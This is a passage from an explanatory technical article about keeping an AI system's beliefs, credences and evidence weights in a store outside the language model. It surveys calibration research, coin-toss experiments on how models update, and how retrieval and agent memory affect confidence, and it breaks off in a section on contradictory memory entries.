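# Storing what an AI system knows, and how sure it is, outside the model that generates its text

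## What an epistemic state is and where a language model keeps it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To answer a question, it needs facts, some measure of how certain those facts are, and a command of grammar and style. All of these are mixed together in the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, so nobody can look up or cross out a single fact as they could in an encyclopaedia. A growing body of research tries to separate the knowledge from the writing. The language model still writes the text, but a separate module holds the facts and the degrees of confidence, and people can read and correct that module without retraining the network.

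The *generator* is the model that produces the text or actions. A *store* is any module outside the generator's weights that holds knowledge or beliefs for the generator. An *epistemic state* consists of what a system takes to be true, how sure it is of each item, and the evidence it relies on.

### From context to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, walk through what happens to them. The network first swaps each token of the input for a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that turn up in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, layers that revise each vector in the light of the others, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one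 about loans. The last layer computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(t | context) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

That distribution is the network's entire output. A small program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. After "Who directed Fight Club?", the program may pick "David", add it to the input and then pick "Fincher" on the next run.

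Training compares the network's predicted distribution with the token that actually came next in the training text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This doesn't directly reward truth, but the network still learns facts because it predicts the word after "Paris is the capital of" better if its weights somehow encode the answer. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are language models rational?* that a model with this training alone has no beliefs in the strict sense, since matching the training text is the only standard its internal states have to meet. They allow that later training that rewards truthful answers can change this.

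### Weights, activations, context

While a language model runs, information can be stored in three places, which differ in how long they keep it and who can access it.

The weights last longest. They are the same for every user and stop changing when training ends, so they give a model no access to anything after its cutoff date (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AI Meets Brain*). A model's *parametric knowledge* is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone.

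Activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes during a single run, can carry a fact that never appears in the text. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a representation of Texas inside the network on the way to the answer "Austin", although neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of unstated step, identifying Stevie Wonder, with prompts about the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

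The context window holds the text that the network receives as input, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any document a user has pasted in. Anyone can read this text. But the network carries nothing over from one run to the next, so the text affects later runs only if another program saves it and supplies it again.

Surveys divide a model's memory in slightly different ways. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups the activations and caches that form during a run as contextual memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates memory held as units of text from memory held as hidden numbers. The second division is more useful for working out who can correct what, because a person can fix a sentence but needs special tools even to find a concept such as Texas in an activation. A store lies outside all of these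 kinds of memory. Its contents usually have to pass through the context window to reach the generator, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program looks up documents and pastes them into the input.

### The parts of an epistemic state

The items in an epistemic state are *propositions*. A proposition is what a sentence states, whatever the wording, so a German and a Portuguese report of the same accident express the same proposition in different tokens. A *credence* is the probability that a system assigns to a proposition being true. It differs from a belief about chances, which is itself a proposition that can have a credence. Someone who has examined a coin carefully may have a credence of 0.99 that it lands heads half the time.

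Credences have to be consistent with one another. If one proposition entails another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, gives the example of a vision system that reports a cup with probability 0.9 and a container with probability 0.6. Every cup is a container, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, and a program can detect this without access to the image.

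A credence does not say how easily it should move. *Evidence weight* does: it is the amount of new evidence needed to shift a credence, measured in observations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, explain it with a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts with no preference between biases and has seen k heads in n tosses should expect heads on the next toss with probability

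p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses estimates the probability of heads as 2/4, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty estimates it as 21/42. Both estimates equal 0.5. If the next toss comes up heads, the first rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.51. Neither new estimate can be computed from 0.5 alone, so the store must also keep n, the number of tosses, which for an ideal observer is the evidence weight.

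*Provenance* is the record of where an item came from and what the system derived it from. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, builds a small version of this record into a layer around a language model. Each claim in the layer has confidence scores and one of four tags, which shows whether the claim came from the model's weights, a document store, an inference rule or the user. The program, not the generator, assigns the tag, based on which route produced the claim.

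An update also depends on where the evidence came from. Much evidence arrives as reports, and a report's *reliability*, the probability that it is correct, determines how much it should count. If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and a source is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, one report from that source moves the credence in the reported answer to 0.8. A second, independent report that agrees and is equally reliable moves it to 0.94 (the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1). If the second source copied the first, the credence should stay at 0.8, but the system needs a record of sources to detect the copying.

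A *justification* is a stored link from a belief to the beliefs or observations that support it. For example, it can link "the meeting will start late" to "the train is delayed", so that if the train turns out not to be delayed, a program can find the belief about the meeting and reconsider it. Provenance may record only a belief's source and date, such as "from the user, in March".

For systems that act, the items often form one joint distribution. A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states of an environment, given everything the system has observed so far. Soru's example is a household security agent whose camera picks up a person with a box at the gate at 22:04. The visitor's purpose is hidden, so the agent's belief state assigns probabilities to delivery, a social visit and theft.

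### Calibration

A system is well *calibrated* when the probabilities it gives match how often its answers are right. Suppose it answers 200 questions, giving 100 of its answers a probability of 90% and the other 100 a probability of 60%. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 70 of the first group are right, it is overconfident about those answers.

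However, a system can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the good case, 150 of 200 answers are correct, so a system that attached 75% to every answer would also be perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also report how well confidence ranks answers, usually with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

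### Why a token probability is not a credence

The network's output probabilities work fairly well as credences in multiple-choice tests, at least before a developer fine-tunes the model. In these tests the whole answer is a single letter, and when a model puts 30% on "A", "A" is correct about 30% of the time.

In free text, the probability a model gives a word is not a reliable measure of its confidence in the proposition. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares two sentences. In the first, a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland, with a probability of 5% on "Finland". The low probability is a useful warning, because Vänern is in Sweden. In the second, the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", again with 5% on the last word. Here the model could still be almost certain that the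 sentence is true, because the other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" and "people", all of which are compatible with Sweden having beautiful lakes.

Two kinds of uncertainty produce the same number. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it: there is a fact about which country Vänern is in. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from variation that no further knowledge would remove, such as the many valid ways to end a sentence about Sweden. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin for the same purpose, since no amount of extra training data gets a forecast of the next toss beyond 50%. A token probability blends the two. (Ahdritz and colleagues went on to train small classifiers on a model's activations to separate them.)

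One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. By this measure, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on question-answering tests when they answered in a word or a sentence. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step first. This is a problem because most assistants people use have had this fine-tuning.

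Hofweber and colleagues propose a formula instead. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", let A be the total probability of all replies that assent and D that of all replies that dissent, and set

credence in p = A / (A + D)

If a model puts probability 0.6 on various forms of yes, 0.2 on various forms of no and the rest on evasions, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Keeling and Street considered a formula of this form and rejected it for two reasons. It ignores replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the proposition but which nobody knows how to combine with a yes. It also gives a different number when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", though the proposition is the same. The second objection seems harder to answer. Hofweber and colleagues themselves add that the method would fail on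 a model able to lie. Even if philosophers accepted the formula, an engineer would still have to question the generator to get each number, and the number would come without an evidence weight.

Token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In a small test of Cochinescu's system, hedging based on the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than not, with an AUC of 0.41. Hedging based on the agreement between eight resampled answers reached 0.66. The analysis was an unplanned addition to the experiment and covered only 60 facts and one very small model (half a billion parameters), so it shows only that this failure can happen.

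### Why separate them

The most obvious reason to store knowledge outside the weights is that it is easier to correct there. Techniques exist for rewriting individual facts inside the weights, and Zhang and colleagues report that one of them scales to tens of thousands of facts, but repeated or batched edits tend to disturb other facts. Deletion from weights is even harder to guarantee, and it matters most for personal data. *MAPLE* (2026), a design for personalised assistants, gives the example of a user whose preference is kept in a text record, so she can see exactly what the system has stored about her and remove it.

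Storing beliefs outside the model also makes the system easier to audit. When the household in Soru's example cancels a parcel it had ordered, exactly one credence changes, the probabilities for the visitor's purpose shift accordingly, and a log records which belief caused the shift. Soru's paper sets out a vision and contains no experiments, so this describes what such a system should do. Finally, developers quite often replace a generator with a better one, and whatever the system has learned in use survives only if it is stored outside the generator.

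Soru goes much further and conjectures that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence without knowledge organised as propositions with coherent credences. A plain language model would refute this conjecture if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation, and across the cases a proposition entails. The practical reasons for using external memory do not depend on the conjecture, but they have to be weighed against the drawbacks of external memory, which Liang and colleagues say include slower answers and irrelevant material in the context.

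### Six tests

"Outside the model" can mean very different things, and a design may provide only some of the benefits. Six tests distinguish the designs.

1. The record lies outside the generator's weights.
2. A person or program can read its credences without asking the generator.
3. It holds enough about the evidence to be revised correctly when new evidence arrives.
4. It records sources, and which items depend on which.
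5. An editor can change one item alone.
6. The generator's output follows the record.

A chatbot might have a text file of notes that a program pastes into the context window at the start of every conversation. Two of the notes might be "Maria works from the Leeds office" and "Book Maria's trains from Leeds".

The file passes the first test. It fails the second because its lines carry no credences. If the chatbot had written "probably works from Leeds", a reader would see the hedge, but somebody would still have to ask the generator what number it stands for. The file also fails the third test. Suppose an email arrives with a Manchester address in Maria's signature. Whether to rewrite the note depends on whether it rests on one stray remark or on two years of calendar entries, and the file does not show which. It fails the fourth test because neither line has a source and nothing links the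 booking instruction to the belief behind it.

The file passes the fifth test because changing one line takes a few seconds, which is much of the appeal of such files. But changing Leeds to Manchester in the first line doesn't change the second, so the chatbot may keep booking trains from the wrong city. The sixth test requires an experiment to measure how often the output agrees with the notes. The generator receives them as ordinary text, and its output also depends on the rest of the conversation and on its weights.

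Richer notes help up to a point. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a record with a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. Anyone can read the probability directly, and the confidence level roughly indicates evidence weight. But the language model rewrites the record at every step after reading new evidence, so the quality of each revision depends on how accurately the model can estimate how much that evidence should change a belief.

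## How firmly a language model holds what it says

If the generator had a usable epistemic state, there would be little reason to build another one outside it. To be usable, that state would have to give sensible probabilities and change them by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Most research has tested the probabilities themselves, and the best current models do fairly well. Less research has tested how models update their probabilities, and the results are worse.

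Li and colleagues use *content* for the probability a model currently gives and *weight* for its evidence weight. Two models can agree on content but differ widely in weight, like one observer who has seen two coin tosses and another who has seen forty. Asking for the current probability can't reveal this difference, so a tester has to add new tosses and see how far the answer moves.

### Measuring weight

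Li and colleagues ran this test on nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. They told each model about a coin with an unknown chance of heads and then gave it a belief about the coin. Some prompts listed every toss in order, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. For an ideal observer these are the same evidence, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Other prompts quoted a source that put the chance of heads at, say, 75%, or instructed the model to assume that figure. In some of the smaller models, the researchers also set the belief by changing the activations instead of using text.

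The researchers then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads. They asked two questions whose answers should agree, one about how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and the other about the probability of heads on the next toss.

Let π be the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the m new tosses. The researchers fitted a line to the answers:

p_after = c + a·π + S·κ

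Here a measures how much of the old belief is left in the new answer, and S measures how strongly the answer responds to the new tosses. The weight is

w = m·a / S

An ideal observer who starts with no preference between biases and has seen n old tosses and m new ones has a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w equals n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or about 0.2. A model with a = 0.57 and S = 0.35 would have a w of 26, so it would treat the 64 old tosses as if there had been only 26. Because w depends on the ratio of a to S, squeezing all of a model's answers towards 50% doesn't lower it.

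### What sixty-four tosses were worth

Across the nine models and both questions, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when the model read a record of them, and as 9 to 151 when it read a summary. The table shows five of the models. For an ideal observer, every cell would be 64.

| Model | Record, hundred-toss question | Summary, hundred-toss question | Record, next-toss question | Summary, next-toss question |
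|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights were no more accurate in larger models. On average they were off by a factor of 2.1 in the models of up to 32 billion parameters and by 2.5 in the three largest. The errors go in both directions, so multiplying by a constant cannot correct them. Some of the averages also combine answers that behaved quite differently. After a summary and sixteen new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion unchanged in 74% of its answers to the hundred-toss question.

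A simpler comparison, with no fitted line, gives the same result. The researchers picked out records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the two moved about the same distance. For Gemma-3-27B, the gap between the estimate after mostly heads and the estimate after mostly tails was 24 points with a summary and 15 with a record, when it should have been about 10 with either.

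Smaller changes in layout also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss responded to sixteen new tosses when they stood on their own line (S = 0.36), but not when they continued the line of the old record. The same model never revised a probability reported by a source when asked about a hundred tosses, but treated the report as worth 54 tosses when asked about the next toss.

Li and colleagues think a model re-reads the text in its context and works out a proportion each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count. The weight would then depend on what this re-reading recovers. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record. The network had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48, so a running total carried forward in the activations could have survived. But the record's effect on Llama-3.1-8B's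 prediction fell to 34% of its former value, and its weight fell to 29%.

The researchers also added a vector to the activations that made a model answer as though it had seen more heads. After sixteen real tosses, at most 12% of this planted belief remained in one 8-billion-parameter model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% of a belief that came from a record. A passage of the same length about a town library left the planted belief in place. Qwen3.8-27B kept the planted belief about as well as one that came from a record, or better. Most of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back over the text, so the re-reading explanation may not fit every architecture. But even in this model, the researchers found no way to add extra weight to a belief through the activations. When they added the difference between the activations for long and short records,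 a record of 8 tosses was still worth only 2 or 3, while a record of 64 was worth 21.

### Writing the counts down

Three of the models also answered the next-toss question after reasoning in text. When they answered directly, a record of 64 tosses was worth 17 to 30 tosses, and a summary was worth 16 to 107. After reasoning, the record and the summary were each worth 58 to 67.

The reasoning texts show why. In nearly all of them, the model wrote down the old heads and tosses, added the new ones and divided. In one example, 7 heads in 16 tosses and 4 heads in 16 more made 11 in 32, and the model answered 34%. The old evidence got the right weight because the written total included it. The answer followed the written total even when the total was wrong. A miscount changed the result in 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, and in 179 of them the model gave the figure that its miscount implied.

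This is good evidence that an explicit state helps, because the count that decided the answer was in plain text, where another program could have checked it and corrected the mistake. The same result is much weaker evidence for a separate module, since the generator wrote the count itself.

Reasoning takes many tokens, and models make mistakes when they count. For a record of 64 tosses plus the new ones, the median answer took between 1,926 and 11,149 tokens depending on the model, more than twice as many as for a summary. Only 64% to 79% of answers matched the true counts after a record, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary.

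Even with reasoning, the models also had no consistent way to weigh testimony. When given a source's report and the source's past accuracy, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and used only the new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often worked out the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mostly either used the tosses alone or mixed the report with them in proportion to the source's accuracy. Reports, unlike tosses, don't come in obvious units. This inconsistency matters more in practice than the success with counting, because much of what an assistant learns from its users comes as reports.

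The newest commercial models did better on the coin. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a 64-toss record a weight of 67 to 72, but gave a summary only 39 to 49. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64, also with reasoning switched off, though about 5% of its replies still contained reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users cannot switch off, gave both 66. Outsiders cannot see how these systems arrive at their answers, so the results don't show whether a network can hold the right weight without calculating it somewhere first. They do show that not all language models fail as the open models did. However, a coin is about the easiest case, because two numbers summarize all the evidence.

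### Do capable models hold beliefs?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. To test this, they ask a model many different questions about one uncertain event, assume that all the answers depend on a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, and check whether an observer who infers z from some of the answers can predict the others.

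They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces the higher result. For each kind they took 500 cases and put 16 questions to the model about each one. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed

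logit Pr(yes) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The condition on β means that a stronger belief must make "yes" more likely. Without a restriction of this kind the test would be empty, because a single number can encode any pattern of answers at all.

In the most capable models, z put between 80% and 95% of pairs of the remaining answers in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also described the same choice in three ways that should lead to the same decision: as a probability threshold of 33%, as a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at 2:1. For strong models, a formula fitted on two of these descriptions predicted decisions under the third. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. For the best models, the answer to one plain request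 for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

This is the best evidence against needing a separate store, at least for the content of beliefs, but it does not bear on their weight. Each case stays fixed while the model answers, so a model that had seen one head in two tosses would do as well on this test as one that had seen twenty in forty.

A further experiment suggests that even here, part of the belief is in the text the model generates. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. The weights were the same every time, so a user who asks what the model believes would get a different answer depending on the reasoning it had just written.

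### Belief states inside the network

There is also evidence from inside the network, and some of it concerns more than the current prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the process but not its current state should keep a belief state η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and update it after each symbol x:

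η_new = η·T(x) / (η·T(x)·1)

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who has seen nothing and an observer who has just seen 1 and then 0 both expect 0 or 1 next with equal probability. But as with the coin, they know different things, because the second observer knows that the next digit is not the random one. If the next digit is 0, the second observer is certain that a 1 will follow, while the first gives that a probability of only 2/3.

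Shai and colleagues looked for such states by fitting a linear formula from the network's activations to the correct η. The fit succeeded, and the network represented belief states differently even when they implied the same next symbol. In one process with many such belief states, distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained 31%.

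These were tiny networks trained on nothing else. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in six ordinary open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models. Predictions settled after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, after which a linear formula recovered the belief state with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer (1 would be perfect). When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards what the new state implied. Replacing it with a random one did not have this effect.

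So even ordinary models build something like a belief state from their context, but it is less clear that they use all of it. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the information beyond what the next prediction requires affects the model's later behavior. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, and even there the output of their main model was typically only as good as that of a predictor that looks back about four letters.

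*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examines how such beliefs change. The researchers gave Llama-3.2 a thousand numbers scattered around 300, then switched to numbers scattered around 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value. Their spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, which is a reasonable response to an unexpected change. The representations of different means lie along a curve, so when the researchers edited the belief by pushing the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 500, the spread of the predictions grew as well. Following the curve kept the spread closer to what they wanted.

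The main difficulty for someone who wants to maintain a system's beliefs is that researchers find these states using examples for which they already know the correct belief. Balcells and colleagues fitted each formula on a thousand such positions. They knew the correct beliefs because they had designed the process, but nobody has a list of correct beliefs about something like where Maria works.

### Asking a model how sure it is

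The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask the model for it. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues showed that models could state calibrated confidence if the prompt was right. *ConfidenceBench* tests 15 more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which are kept private so that the answers can't leak into training data. Some questions require careful arithmetic. Others are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

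The score is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although Google released it more recently than most of the others.

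The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of its answers right, and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong.

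Small models are much worse at this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), argues that this is to be expected because a stated confidence is more generated text, and the model has learned how people talk about being sure, not how often they are right. That may explain the stated confidence, but the network itself seems to contain better information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the activations, in a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs the stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match that signal reduced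 the calibration error.

Training can bring out some of this information. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence gave low confidence for most of its mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks when a model is first fine-tuned to use a wide range of confidence levels and then trained with reinforcement learning.

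### From weak beliefs to a separate store

The argument that designers should store an AI system's beliefs outside its language model needs more premises than the one people usually give, which is that language models hold beliefs badly.

1. A system that learns from evidence needs a credence and an evidence weight for each belief, and neither should change with the wording.
2. Generators often lack the right weight, or show a different one for each wording.
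3. People and programs cannot reliably read or correct the beliefs inside a generator's activations.
4. Neither better training nor written reasoning will fix these problems.
5. An outside module can hold the credence and the weight, and the generator's answers will follow it.

An assistant that works with the same people for months clearly needs both numbers, though they matter less in a chatbot that answers one question and forgets it. The evidence that generators lack the right weight is strong for open models answering directly, and weaker for the newest commercial ones. The experiments tested only evidence given in the prompt. None measured how many observations it would take to change a fact that a model learned in training, so the claim that "the weights hold beliefs badly" goes further than the coin results support. The claim about reading and correcting beliefs looks right for now,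 because the methods that work depend on knowing the correct answer in advance.

The case for Soru's proposed Semantic Bayesian World Models, which would put coherent credences in a separate layer, has a gap in the claim that nothing else will work. Training has already improved stated confidence, and Gemini 4 Argon's results on the coin suggest that weight might improve too. Written reasoning brought weight close to the correct value in three open models without a new module.

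An outside module does not guarantee a correct answer either. Li and colleagues did not test external memory or retrieval, but their summaries closely resemble what a memory file would add to a prompt, including the exact counts. Models that answered directly from those summaries gave 64 tosses a weight anywhere from 9 to 151. So a system that stores the right counts but leaves the update to the generator could easily produce the wrong answer. Either the store has to do the arithmetic, or the generator has to do it in writing. Even then, the generator may give a sensible probability and act against it.

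The better argument for a store is that it lasts and takes little computation to update. The model's reasoning text is lost after the conversation unless a program saves it, and a saved count that later conversations use is already a simple store. If a program keeps "27 heads in 64 tosses" and adds the new tosses itself, the update takes two additions, while the model may need thousands of tokens and still miscount.

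## What retrieval, agent memory and tools provide

Few systems in everyday use keep counts like these outside the generator. Most store text, such as documents, notes on past conversations and the output of other programs, and paste the parts that seem relevant into the context window.

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a town's footbridge opened. The town council's website gives 2011, and a travel blog gives 2013. Suppose also that the council gets dates like this right 90% of the time and the blog 60%. If the assistant starts with no preference between the two dates, one of them is right, and neither source copied the other, the odds in favour of 2011 are

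(0.9 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 : 1

so the credence in 2011 should be about 0.86. To work this out, a system has to keep both dates, know which source gave which, and have some measure of how reliable each source is.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation begins with indexing. A program cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector q as well and compares it with the vector d of each passage:

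similarity(q, d) = q·d / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Many systems also run a keyword search, which ranks passages higher if they share words with the question, especially rare words, and merge the two rankings. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, give a passage a score of 1/(60 + r) for being in place r on a list and add its scores from the two lists. A passage that comes first on one list and third on the other gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. The program then pastes the top few passages into the context window along with the question, and the generator writes an answer.

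None of these numbers depends on whether the passage is true. Both web pages are about the same bridge opening, so both should score highly, and swapping 2011 for 2013 on either would probably change its score very little. If the blog's wording is closer to the user's, the blog ranks first.

A relevant passage may also lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it has all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant to the question of which country Ali lives in, but it isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient. A context that contradicts itself is insufficient, so the two web pages together aren't sufficient to answer when the bridge opened. The blog alone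 would be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be correct. A search that missed the council's page would therefore return a sufficient context that probably leads to the wrong date.

A document collection clearly passes two of the six tests, because its text is stored outside the generator's weights and an editor can change one passage without changing the others. It partly passes the test on sources, because the program can keep each page's address but usually has no record of where the blog got its date. It contains no credences for a program to read. The number of passages that agree is not an evidence weight either, since ten websites may have copied the same press release. Nothing forces the generator's answer to follow the passages, and any confidence attached to that answer also comes from the generator.

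### Confidence after retrieval

Retrieved text can make the generator's confidence much more accurate or somewhat less accurate, depending mainly on whether the text contains the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested open models of about 7 billion parameters on simple factual questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among sixteen sampled answers. For a Llama model answering in English, the Brier score was 0.127 without any documents. It improved to 0.026 when one of ten passages supported the right answer, and worsened to 0.192 when all ten were irrelevant. For a Qwen model answering in Chinese, the three scores were 0.250, 0.078 and 0.261. With only irrelevant passages, the models also tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly with no passages.

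Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found much worse calibration under more ordinary conditions. They gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages for each question, chosen by a search program, and asked the models to state their confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error. Averaged across four sets of questions, it was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method, which means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by 41 to 58 percentage points on average.

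The two studies don't really conflict. In their good case, Zhou and colleagues made sure that a supporting passage was present, and real searches often miss it. Even in one standard test that supplies passages with its questions, Joren and colleagues classed the passages as insufficient for 55% of the questions. How researchers measure confidence also matters. With one supporting passage in ten, the Llama model scored 0.026 when Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between samples, and 0.208 when they asked the model for its answer and a confidence number.

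In another experiment, similar to the bridge case, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, then added two passages, written by another language model, that gave false answers. The models picked one answer, and their average confidence hardly changed, but calibration error rose by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other compared with the correct passage alone. If an assistant does this with the bridge and answers "2013, 90% sure", the user can't tell from the number that the council's website disagrees. Adding passages unrelated to the question raised the models' confidence.

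Liu and colleagues propose that a model facing contradictory passages should give the answer and confidence it would have given without any passages, because it can't reliably tell which passage is right. They fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples that followed this rule and two similar ones, and report that calibration error fell by 10.9% on questions like those in the training set and by 8.0% on others. The rule makes sense when nobody knows anything about the sources. For the bridge, it would ignore the 6:1 odds in favour of 2011, and a model that never learned about such a small bridge would have to guess.

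Retrieval also makes models less likely to decline a question. Joren and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o only from 34% to 31%. Some of this is an improvement, since the documents answer some of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers got better results by using a simple statistical formula, rather than the generator, to decide when to withhold an answer. They trained it on two inputs, the generator's confidence and another model's classification of the context as sufficient or insufficient. The share of correct answers among those given rose by 2 to 10%.

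### What agent memory does with a contradiction

A document collection usually contains what other people wrote. An agent with a memory writes its own entries, from conversations and from its own work, so it needs a way to handle a new entry that contradicts an old one. For example, the assistant might save one date for the bridge's opening from the council's page in March and a different date from the blog in June.

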